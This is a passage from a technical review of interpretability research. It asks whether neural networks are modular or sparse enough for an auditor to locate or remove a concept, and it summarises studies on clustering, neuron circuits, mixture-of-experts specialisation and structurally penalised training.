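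In a very small network, one can sometimes prove that a concept is absent. A network with only the units x₁ and x₂ and a linear output cannot compute whether the languages match, because no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ equals their product on all four combinations. Adding two ReLU units between these units and the output makes the computation possible.

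## How modular and sparse ordinary networks already are

Training a network under structural constraints usually reduces its performance somewhat, so it is worth doing only if concepts are hard to find in ordinary networks. Researchers have tried to measure how hard they are to find, first by looking for clusters among the connections of image classifiers and more recently by examining single neurons in large language models.

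### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which each unit is a point and the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight. They divided the units into 12 groups and scored the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = the sum over all groups of (strength of the connections leaving the group) / (total connection strength of the group's units)

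Suppose the strengths of the connections inside a group add up to 4 and those of the connections leaving it add up to 2. Each internal connection is counted twice, once at each end, so the group's total is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, and the group adds 2/10 = 0.2 to the n-cut. Twelve groups with no connections between them would score 0. If every group were connected as strongly to each of the others as to itself, eleven twelfths of its total would come from connections to other groups, and the n-cut would be about 11. Finding the best possible division is too slow for a large network, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, a fast approximate method.

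Clusters can also appear by chance when a few weights are much larger than the rest. To check for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and clustered the shuffled networks too. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, the clusters depend on where training put the large weights, not just on how many there are.

The results varied with the type of network. Small classifiers of digits and clothing, with four hidden layers of 256 units, had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 before training, which is close to no clustering. Training nearly always lowered the n-cut. Pruning 90 percent of the weights lowered it further in most cases, and networks trained with dropout were also more clustered than their shuffled copies. In small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, pruning did not make them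 more clustered than their shuffled copies. Medium-sized networks were usually more clustered than their copies only if they had both dropout and pruning. But all six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were more clustered than their shuffled copies.

A network can have a low n-cut even if most of it is not modular. Some of the small classifiers scored almost zero because a few units had become disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks because the score gave little information about the remaining units.

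They also tested whether clusters form when a task has separate parts. Each image showed two digits side by side. In one version the two digits always matched, so a network could use either. In the other they were random and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum, so the network had to recognise both and combine them. Networks trained on the second version were more clustered than their shuffled copies by a wider margin, as expected, but their n-cuts were no lower than those of networks trained on the first.

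The n-cut is computed from weights alone, so it doesn't show what a cluster does. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod and colleagues (2021) ablated whole clusters and compared the damage with that from ablating random groups of units. They also checked whether the units in a cluster respond to similar features of the input. Even when clusters were based only on weights, ablating them tended to do more damage than ablating random groups, and their units tended to respond to more similar features. A cluster is therefore a sensible place to start looking for a concept, though part of the concept may lie outside it.

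In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) looked for the weights that carry out a given function. They froze a trained network and learned a mask, which assigns each weight a one (keep) or a zero (switch off). They trained the mask to keep as few weights as possible while the network still performed a chosen subtask. Comparing the masks for two subtasks shows which weights they share. When the task was to add two separate pairs of numbers, the networks they tested tended to learn addition twice, even though the same weights could have done both additions. An auditor who found one set of addition weights and deleted it would leave the other in place.

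### Sparse autoencoders and the return to neurons

For several years, most researchers thought single neurons in language models were the wrong place to look. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic. The alternative was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f, and then rebuilds x from f:

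f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)
rebuilt x = Vf + b

Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the constants b and c to keep the rebuilding error small, with a penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero. Each activation vector is then approximated by a sum of a few directions, the columns of V, and a researcher labels a direction by reading the texts that activate it. The rebuilding is never perfect, so an auditor who finds no feature for Spanish still has to consider the part of x that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

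In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons really do worse than these features. They used the language model Llama 3.1 8B and a standard set of sentences for testing subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They measured this preference, m, as the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

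Ablating every neuron separately would take far too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect. They paired each sentence with one whose subject had the other number, such as "The athletes that the managers like", and computed

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the altered sentence) × (slope of m with respect to the activation)

The slope is the rate at which m changes as the neuron's activation increases. It varies from point to point because the network is nonlinear. Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages the slope over several points between the two activations, ten in this case. Arora and colleagues compared it with RelP, which calculates the slope only once, in a simplified copy of the model where the nonlinear parts act as fixed multipliers. For instance, RelP holds the attention weights between words at their values for the current sentence.

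They then kept the neurons with the highest attributions, set all the others to their average values and ran the original model. Two scores describe the result:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with everything ablated) / (m in the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m in the full model − m with everything ablated)

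A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it preserves the whole preference by itself, and a completeness of 0, because none of the preference remains without it. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the model's MLPs came close to both values. Circuits of around 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour.

Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues explain that neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the output of the whole MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features.

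Completeness is the more useful score for checking that a model lacks a concept. Since the preference disappeared when the circuit was turned off, no backup elsewhere restored it on these sentences. But the sentences followed only four patterns, with 40 test pairs for each, and other sentences may involve other neurons. The scores also don't measure what else the 200 neurons do, so deleting them could damage much more than verb agreement. Faithfulness in this sense compares only outputs, so a circuit can score 1 and still reach the answer in a different way from the full model.

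### Neurons with one main job

In most current language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. The neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds a vector in the opposite direction. Cammarata therefore counts the two signs, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

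The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata found a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Neurons often extend from one pattern to a neighbouring one like this during training. Someone trying to understand the neuron may be happy to call this one job, but trying to delete "do it yourself" would also damage whatever the model does with "iy". The figure also depends on how weak activations are counted. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats the percentage as only a rough guide.

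Cammarata's work on image classifiers suggests that ordinary design choices strongly affect how interpretable neurons are. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early classifier, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. With architectural changes that later researchers had introduced to make deep networks learn better, 99 to 100 percent were, using the same amount of training data and the same network size. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly interpretable, but neurons in the smaller ones stood for broader concepts. If a network has one neuron for all cars, an auditor can't remove only its concept of a sports car by deleting a neuron.

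In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by using them to make predictions. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's activation on each word. Replacing an ablated neuron's strong activations with these estimates repaired 73 percent of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. Agents could also write texts that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These tests are demanding, but comparison with random text is the easiest version of the first one. An auditor would more often need to distinguish similar concepts, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

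Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. They identified these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which averages, over many positions in many texts, how a small change inside the model affects what it goes on to predict. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and offer an improved version that mostly excludes them. Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. An auditor can therefore interpret neurons in different layers in much the same way.

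When the researchers used neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers may have done better because they can combine many units, and the model's information about harm is spread over more units than the researchers selected.

### How many neurons a model uses at once

A model can have readable neurons and still use too many of them for anyone to check. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss, or prediction error, from rising more than 2.9 percent, the increase Tigges and colleagues accepted in their test. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed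 was still about twenty times as high. The same happened in the other three families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

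This is consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons, because predicting ordinary text takes much more than making a verb agree with its subject. But it means an auditor of a larger model has more neurons to examine for each token, even though they are a smaller share of the total. Searching for backups among sets of neurons is infeasible at this scale, since 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs, before counting larger sets.

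### Connections that exist only because space is short

Even if every neuron had a single function, the connections between features could still mislead an auditor. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because the residual stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. If this is right, readable neurons still pass information to each other through a residual stream where features are in superposition.

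*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) shows how this crowding affects the connections. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The direct effects of each token on the score of each possible next token form a table of about 16.8 million entries (4,096 × 4,096). But the model computes the whole table from two matrices of about a million numbers each, so it cannot set the entries independently, and getting some right forces unwanted values on others.

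An entry in such a table is called a virtual weight. The researchers also replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder with 4,096 features. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from its input. They then converted the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions. Some of these are interference weights, which exist only because features share dimensions, and which do nothing useful or make predictions worse.

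For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict the final "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to a next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E", because its other paths push "utions" down and all give "E" a fairly high score.

To separate useful weights from interference, the researchers measured two properties. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimate it as

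effectiveness = ½ × the average over texts of Varₚ(a)

where a lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and Varₚ is the variance of those contributions under the model's predicted probabilities. Take a weight that raises the score of one token by 1. If the token has probability q, the variance is q(1 − q). On a text where q is 0.3, half of this is 0.105. Where q is 0.0001, it is 0.00005, about 2,000 times less. A weight can therefore be large and have almost no effect if it pushes towards a token that the rest of the model has already made very unlikely. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

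The second property is helpfulness, the average rise in loss when the weight is ablated. If the loss falls, the weight was harmful. Helpfulness is a more direct measure of usefulness, but it takes much more computation, so the researchers could only estimate it for the whole model from samples.

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so an auditor cannot find the circuits by looking only for large weights. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of both kinds. Removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07 nats and still left about 50 million virtual weights for a one-layer model.

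A better measure of importance may not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average. Keeping 90 percent of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4 percent of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, still more than the model's number of parameters. Keeping 99 percent would take about 45 million. These estimates ignore the effects of removing many weights together. The researchers suspect that a different choice of features would give a sparser description, and their transcoder had some polysemantic features.

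Hardly any connection between features is missing in an ordinary model, which makes it hard to use missing connections to prove that a concept is absent. An auditor also cannot delete the useless connections individually, because the strength of each connection (its virtual weight) is a product of the model's matrices, and changing one matrix entry alters many virtual weights at once. One response is to train a model with mostly zero weights from the start.

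### Experts that specialise without being told to

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router chooses which experts process each token. Usually nobody assigns topics to the experts. If they specialised by concept anyway, an auditor would have ready-made modules to examine and remove.

In *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for specialisation by language in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They listed the experts that the router chose most often for each language. To measure the overlap between two languages, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 30 with 18 experts in common, for example, have an overlap of 18/42, or 0.43. The table gives the average overlap with English in the early, middle and late layers.

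| Language | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that early and late layers are more language-specific, while more of the processing in middle layers is shared across languages. This fits the late layers well. It also fits the early layers for Bengali, Swahili and Thai, but Russian and Japanese overlap with English about as much in the early layers as in the middle ones.

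Languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Swahili, repeatedly used the same small set of experts, so low overlap with English doesn't mean that each language has its own module. Removing the experts that Swahili uses most might therefore damage Bengali too.

A training experiment by Zheng and colleagues also suggests that languages share experts. They selected 128 experts for Indonesian and trained only those, on Indonesian questions. The model's score on Indonesian rose from 26.9 to 31.8, but its score on Swahili also rose, from 27.1 to 30.1, and on Russian from 27.0 to 29.5. Some of this is by design, because the selection included middle-layer experts that all the languages use. For Bengali, the choice of experts made little difference. Training the selected experts raised the score from 51.5 to 54.2, and training 128 random ones raised it to 53.5.

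Specialised experts can also make the neurons inside them look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that an expert's neurons respond strongly to only a few distinct tokens among those the router sends to that expert. But the neurons looked almost as selective when the same tokens were grouped with a standard clustering method instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

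### Minor jobs and concepts outside the neurons

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 percent of their range. A description based on these activations captures a neuron's main function well but can miss a rare one. For example, they describe a neuron that responds mostly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. If it is labelled "Colorado", an auditor checking whether the model has the concept of a tornado may never look at it. They also found some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic.

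Weak activations could matter to a rare concept even if they hardly matter on average. Suppose 1 percent of the test text is in Spanish, and the model normally predicts Spanish as well as everything else. If removing the weak activations almost quadrupled the loss on Spanish and changed nothing else, the average loss would rise by 2.9 percent, the same rise that Tigges and colleagues describe as modest. Nothing suggests that anything so extreme happened, but we cannot rule it out from the average alone.

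The choice of texts matters for the same reason. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* whether the findings about neurons would hold for nonsense text, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, or prompts designed to get around its safety training. The last case would particularly concern auditors looking for hazardous knowledge.

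Finally, these studies of neurons cover only the MLPs, and a model can represent a concept elsewhere. Before any neuron acts, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the list for a common Spanish word may already mark it as Spanish. Attention heads can then carry this information to other positions in the text. If an auditor deleted every neuron with "Spanish" in its description, the lists and the heads would remain.

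## Small networks trained for modules, short connections or sparse activity

Ordinary training rewards a network only for good predictions, so any modules or readable neurons are a by-product. Some researchers also penalize long connections, connections between modules or activity in many units at once, and compare the resulting network with an ordinary one trained on the same task. Most of these networks are small enough to inspect closely, so researchers can check whether the imposed structure separates concepts.

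### A price on distance

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which lays out each layer's units in a row and minimises

loss = prediction error + λ × the sum over all connections of d·|w|

Here w is a connection's weight, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments on formulas, a connection to the unit directly above has length 0.1, and one that spans the full width of the row has length 2.1. The penalty for the same weight is therefore 21 times as large on the longest connection as on the shortest. If all connections had the same length, the penalty would encourage sparse weights but not local ones.

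Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor layout. Suppose a useful unit sits at the right end of its row and its inputs are on the left. Moving its role to the left in small steps would weaken working connections before their replacements were ready, making predictions worse. Every 200 steps, the method therefore takes the units with the largest total weights and swaps each with another unit in its layer if this reduces the penalty on connection length. Both units keep their weights, so the network computes the same function with shorter connections.

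In one task, the network receives four numbers and has to compute two formulas:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)
y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The first formula ignores x₁ and x₃, and the second ignores x₂ and x₄. The network starts with connections between all units in neighbouring layers, and nothing tells it that the problem has two halves. After training, its diagram shows two separate modules side by side, one running from x₂ and x₄ to y₁ and the other from x₁ and x₃ to y₂. Someone who had never seen the formulas could infer from the diagram that y₂ does not depend on x₂. So few connections remain that Liu and colleagues could also work out how the network squares a number:

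x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84·σ(1.53x), where σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At x = 1 this gives 0.98 and at x = −1 it gives 0.83, so the network's square is only approximate.

The diagram shows every weight as a line whose thickness depends on the weight's size, but the thinnest lines are too faint to see, so the diagram does not yet prove independence. An auditor would have to set the faint weights to exactly zero and confirm that the network still works before the argument from missing paths applies.

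### Concepts that modules share

The other tasks divide less neatly into separate modules. When the targets were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², the network kept three active units in one layer, one for each square. Each unit is easy to interpret, but x₁² contributes to all three outputs, so deleting its unit would damage all of them. Because the targets share terms, a network could avoid sharing units only by computing the same square several times.

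A network that learned to add two numbers modulo 59 (so that 58 + 3 gives 2) ended up with three modules. Two of them place the numbers on circles, like the hours on a clock face, and the third places them on a bow-tie shape in three dimensions. The intact network was always right. Without one module, its accuracy fell to 15, 29 or 34 percent, depending on which module was missing, while guessing would be right less than 2 percent of the time. Each module seems to supply part of the evidence for the answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but a majority of three should usually survive the loss of one voter. An auditor who deleted any one module would damage the network's ability to add but not eliminate that ability.

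A small transformer received one example of a rule y = w·x and had to apply the same w to a new x. Its connections became very sparse, but no single unit encoded w. Pairs of units encoded it nonlinearly. A linear probe might therefore miss part of a concept that a network uses, even if the network is sparse.

The closest match between a unit and a concept came from a network that learned to combine rearrangements of four objects. Only nine units remained active in its input layer, and one of them had the value +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number.

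Performance dropped slightly for classification and more for precise calculation. Accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent. On the task with the shared squares, the error rose about eightfold, though from a very low level. The layout also varies from one training run to the next. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights of the addition network produced a noticeably different set of connections. An auditor would therefore need a new map for each trained network.

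### Testing the method with automated circuit search

Liu and colleagues judged their networks mostly by eye. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) asked whether their training method also helps a program find circuits. Nainani trained five digit classifiers that differed in their penalties and in whether units could swap places, then searched each one for circuits that detect circles and straight lines.

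To find the circuit for circles, the program ran the network on a 3 and copied in activations from a run on an 8, one unit at a time. If a copied activation moved the output towards the output for an 8, the unit was a candidate for the circuit. The program did the same with 5s and 6s. The table compares the circuits it found. The gap is the difference between the circuit's scores and the full network's, so lower is better. Sparsity is the share of connections missing from the circuit.

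| Training | Gap, circles | Sparsity, circles | Gap, lines | Sparsity, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 86.4% | 7.12 | 86.4% |
| Penalty on weights | 2.34 | 95.5% | 1.38 | 95.6% |
| Penalty on weights, with swaps | 1.95 | 96.3% | 1.69 | 95.8% |
| Penalty on weight times distance | 1.80 | 98.2% | 1.47 | 98.1% |
| Penalty on weight times distance, with swaps | 1.27 | 98.6% | 1.33 | 98.4% |

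The full method did best on both tasks, but the plain penalty on weights gave most of the improvement over ordinary training. For lines, the gaps of 1.38 and 1.33 are well within each other's margins of error. A penalty on weights may also shrink all of a network's scores, which would make the gap smaller even if the circuit were no better. The two circuits for circles had similar accuracy, 97.0 percent with the full method and 96.1 percent with the plain penalty.

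Nainani also expected modular networks to speed up the search by narrowing it. The search took 93.8 seconds for circles in the network trained with the full method and 95.4 seconds in the ordinary one. The difference is presumably so small because the program tries every activation, whether or not the network has modules. Training with swaps needed about 1.5 times as much memory.

The experiment identifies units that distinguish one digit from another, which is not quite the same as finding a concept. To find a circuit for straight lines, the program compared 4s with 9s. Both usually contain a straight line, and an obvious difference is the closed loop of the 9, so the "line" circuit may detect loops. According to the study, penalties might also pack several concepts into each remaining unit, which could make even a small circuit hard to interpret.

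### Modules that control movement

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. The networks steered an agent through small grids. In two tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three, the agent had to avoid moving obstacles. In a third, it had to reach the correct key out of two. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units.

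They replaced the penalty on each weight with its logarithm, roughly log(d·|w| + 1). The original penalty is the same for two connections of weight 1 as for one of weight 2, if all have the same length. For a length of 1, the new penalty is 2·log 2, or 1.39, for the pair and log 3, or 1.10, for the single connection. The network can therefore reduce its penalty by relying on a few strong connections. After this stage of training, the researchers deleted the weakest weights and trained the network further without the penalty.

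As the penalty grew stronger, the networks split into modules for different directions of movement. For example, one module linked the horizontal positions of objects to the left and right actions, and another linked vertical positions to up and down. The modules could become fully separate in the obstacle tasks, but in the key task both still used the identity of the correct key at every penalty strength, because the right move in either direction depends on which key is correct.

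Soligo and colleagues adapted the Louvain algorithm to find modules without relying on a diagram. The algorithm groups units whose connections are stronger than chance would predict, but the original version tended to split modules between layers. Their version sets the inputs aside at first, then assigns each to the group it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises the sum of two scores. The first is the share of a group's total connection strength that stays inside the group. The second measures how well the groups match another grouping, based on which units are active together.

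Setting all of a module's parameters to −50 more or less disables it, which makes it possible to test what the module does. In one three-dimensional network, disabling a module reduced forward and backward movements by 83 percent. In a strongly penalised network for the key task, it reduced up and down movements by 95 percent. The modules in a more weakly penalised network for the same task were less distinct. Disabling one module reduced up and down movements by 91 percent, but disabling the other reduced left and right movements by only 42 percent.

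When the signs of a module's parameters were reversed instead, the agent still moved but chose wrongly. In the strongly penalised network for the key task, up and down moves that ended an episode led to 37 successes for every failure before either change. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 with the module disabled and to 1 to 103 with its signs reversed. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the module controls up and down movement. The agent still made a few of these moves with the module disabled, so the rest of the network could occasionally produce them.

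By the time modules first appeared, the success rate had fallen by 11 to 13 percent in the obstacle tasks and by 0.8 percent in the key task. The networks also had at least about 90 percent fewer parameters, which makes them easier to inspect even if they don't divide into modules.

The method also exposed a flaw in a network that played Pong. The diagram showed strong connections from the opponent's position, which is useful only because this opponent follows the ball. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the network, which then performed only slightly worse. The retrained network never receives the opponent's position directly, but it might still estimate it from the ball's position.

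### Units on a sheet

A topographic network also gives its units positions, usually on a flat sheet, but it encourages neighbours to behave alike instead of shortening their connections. The idea comes from the brain, where nearby neurons often respond to similar things. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, built a language model of this kind. It has 12 transformer blocks, and each attention or MLP output lies on its own sheet of 28 by 28 units. For each sheet they add this penalty to the usual loss:

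spatial loss = ½ × (1 − corr(r, 1/distance))

Here r is the list of correlations between the activations of each pair of units, and corr measures how well this list matches the list of inverse distances. The loss is zero if correlation rises in exact proportion to inverse distance. To save computation, training applies the penalty to five small neighbourhoods of each sheet at a time.

The model developed patches of units that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, and other patches that respond more to verbs or to nouns. The verb and noun clustering was moderate when measured unit by unit and strong after the researchers blurred the activations to imitate a brain scanner. However, blurring averages neighbouring units together, which makes any sheet of units look smoother. The model's loss on new text was 3.075, against 2.966 for the same model without the spatial penalty,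 so its perplexity was about 12 percent higher. It scored slightly lower on a grammar test and about the same on a set of other language tasks.

The penalty makes auditing harder because it is designed to spread a concept over many units. If neighbours respond alike, a concept that one unit detects will probably also show up in the units around it, so the auditor has to remove a whole patch. Rathi and colleagues also left the model fully connected, so the auditor cannot rely on missing paths between units.

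Other researchers have extended the approach to more kinds of model. *TopoNets* (2025) applied a different topographic penalty to several image classifiers and to language models, including one with 125 million parameters. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) placed units for vision, sound and language on a single sheet.

In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) tested whether the penalty from *TopoNets* makes a model easier to interpret. The penalty is α times the sum of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² over neighbouring units i and j, where wᵢ is unit i's weight vector. They trained vision transformers on 100 classes of photographs. For 20 of the classes, they took the 16 units that the class activated most and copied their activations into a run on an image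 of another class. They compared the effect on the output with that of copying the activations of 16 random units.

In ordinary models, the chosen units had 1.68 times the effect of random ones. With the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.79, so a small set of units had more influence on the answer. The selectivity of single neurons barely changed, going from 0.234 to 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure counts only the 100 classes as concepts, so it would miss a neuron for a texture that many classes share. Accuracy fell from 61.2 to 59.6 percent.

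Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 units by activity, not position, and the units were spread widely over the sheet of 16 by 24. The average distance between them was 9.9, compared with 10.6 in an ordinary model, which is the same as for random units. An auditor who cut out one region of the sheet would miss many of the units that matter most for a class. The gain in influence is also less certain than it would be with 60 independent measurements, because the 60 measurements come from only three networks per setting. A test that compared the networks gave p = 0.08.

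### Separate clusters, mixed tasks

One can also reward modules directly, without giving units a position. Filan and colleagues had done this for small networks in 2021, with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler measure. They assign the units on both sides of a weight matrix to clusters and compute the clusterability C:

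C = (sum of w² over connections inside clusters) / (sum of w² over all connections)

If two connections inside clusters have weight 3 and two between clusters have weight 1, then C = 18/20 = 0.9. With k equal clusters and random weights, C is about 1/k. An ordinary image classifier reached only about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance gives 0.5. Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to minimise

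loss = prediction error − λC

The four clusters were equal blocks of units, fixed in advance. A small transformer could learn modular addition perfectly with every component fully divided.

To measure the size of circuits in a classifier of small photographs, the researchers removed, one by one, the connections that did not contribute to recognising a given class. The circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 percent more parameters than those in the clustered one. The penalty had already removed the connections between clusters, but these were only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters (less than 0.4 percent), too few to explain the difference, so training must also have rearranged the rest.

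However, the clusters did not become more specialised by task. Golechha and colleagues tested this by running the network with only one cluster active and then with only that cluster switched off. In the clustered classifier, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but the blocks of an ordinary network divided in the same way also specialised in particular classes. A version of the language model Gemma, trained on chemistry questions, showed hardly any specialisation by topic with or without clusters, and the clustered version performed worse. For about 80 percent of the test examples, no single cluster in a clustered GPT-2 could predict the right answer.

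This is because the loss depends on the weights and not on what the input means. Suppose one module computes half of the evidence that a text is Spanish and half of the evidence that it is about chess, while a second module computes the other halves, and the output layer adds them up. No connection runs between the modules, so C has its maximum value of 1, yet both modules contain both concepts. The circuit for Spanish may even be small, since it needs only a few units from each module. The clustering would help an auditor find that circuit, but it would not help them remove Spanish by deleting a module.

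In an ordinary GPT-2, three or four clusters could each give the right answer alone on a large share of examples, while in the clustered version usually only one or two could. This is encouraging for auditors because fewer components that can stand in for each other would mean fewer combinations to test, at least on these examples.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) similarly found that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation. The study extracted circuits for 100 classes and compared them only when they reproduced their models' decisions equally well, on about 90 percent of images. Any comparison of circuit sizes needs such matching, because a circuit can look smaller just because it reproduces less of the model's behavior.

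### What makes a module specialise

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied a case where specialisation should be easy. Their network had two modules of 25 units. Each module saw one handwritten digit and had to recognise it, but the correct answer also depended on whether the two digits were both even, both odd or different in this respect. In principle, then, the modules needed to exchange only one bit of information. The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed. The standard measure of modularity is then

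Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when they are separate. A network with Q above 0.4 is considered very modular, and here has fewer than one in nine of the possible connections between modules. Yet at that level the modules were only weakly specialised, and another network could still extract much information about one module's digit from the other module. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections between the modules remained. The two other measures, one based on ablation, showed the same trend.

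Béna and Goodman found more specialisation when the two modules were too small for either to do the whole task, and when each had its own input. They found less when the two digits tended to match, because knowing one digit then gives information about the other. Concepts in real data are often correlated too. Horses usually appear against green backgrounds and cars against grey ones, so a module for horses may also learn to detect grass.

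Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, made modules compete for inputs. They divided a layer of an image classifier into four modules and, for each image, kept only the module with the strongest activations. The strengths also give each module a probability, and training minimises an added loss:

added loss = average entropy for a single image − entropy of the average over all images

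Entropy is 0 if one module has all the probability, and ln 4 (about 1.39) if all four are equally likely. The first term therefore makes the choice of module clear for each image, and the second spreads the images over all the modules. Neither term uses the images' labels.

They then measured how much information the choice of module gives about an image's class, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1.39.

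| Training | Accuracy | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.649 |

Competition made the modules far more informative but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Modules came to handle broad groups such as dogs or vehicles. With 100 classes and four modules used equally, each module has to cover about 25 classes, so it cannot represent just one. With 16 modules, the groups were narrower, but accuracy fell to 56.8 percent.

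The ablation results are less favorable. In each of two successive layers, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that handled it most often, then removed one module at a time and measured how many percentage points of accuracy that module's classes and all other classes lost.

| Training | First layer: own classes | First layer: others | Second layer: own classes | Second layer: others |
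|---|---|---|---|---|
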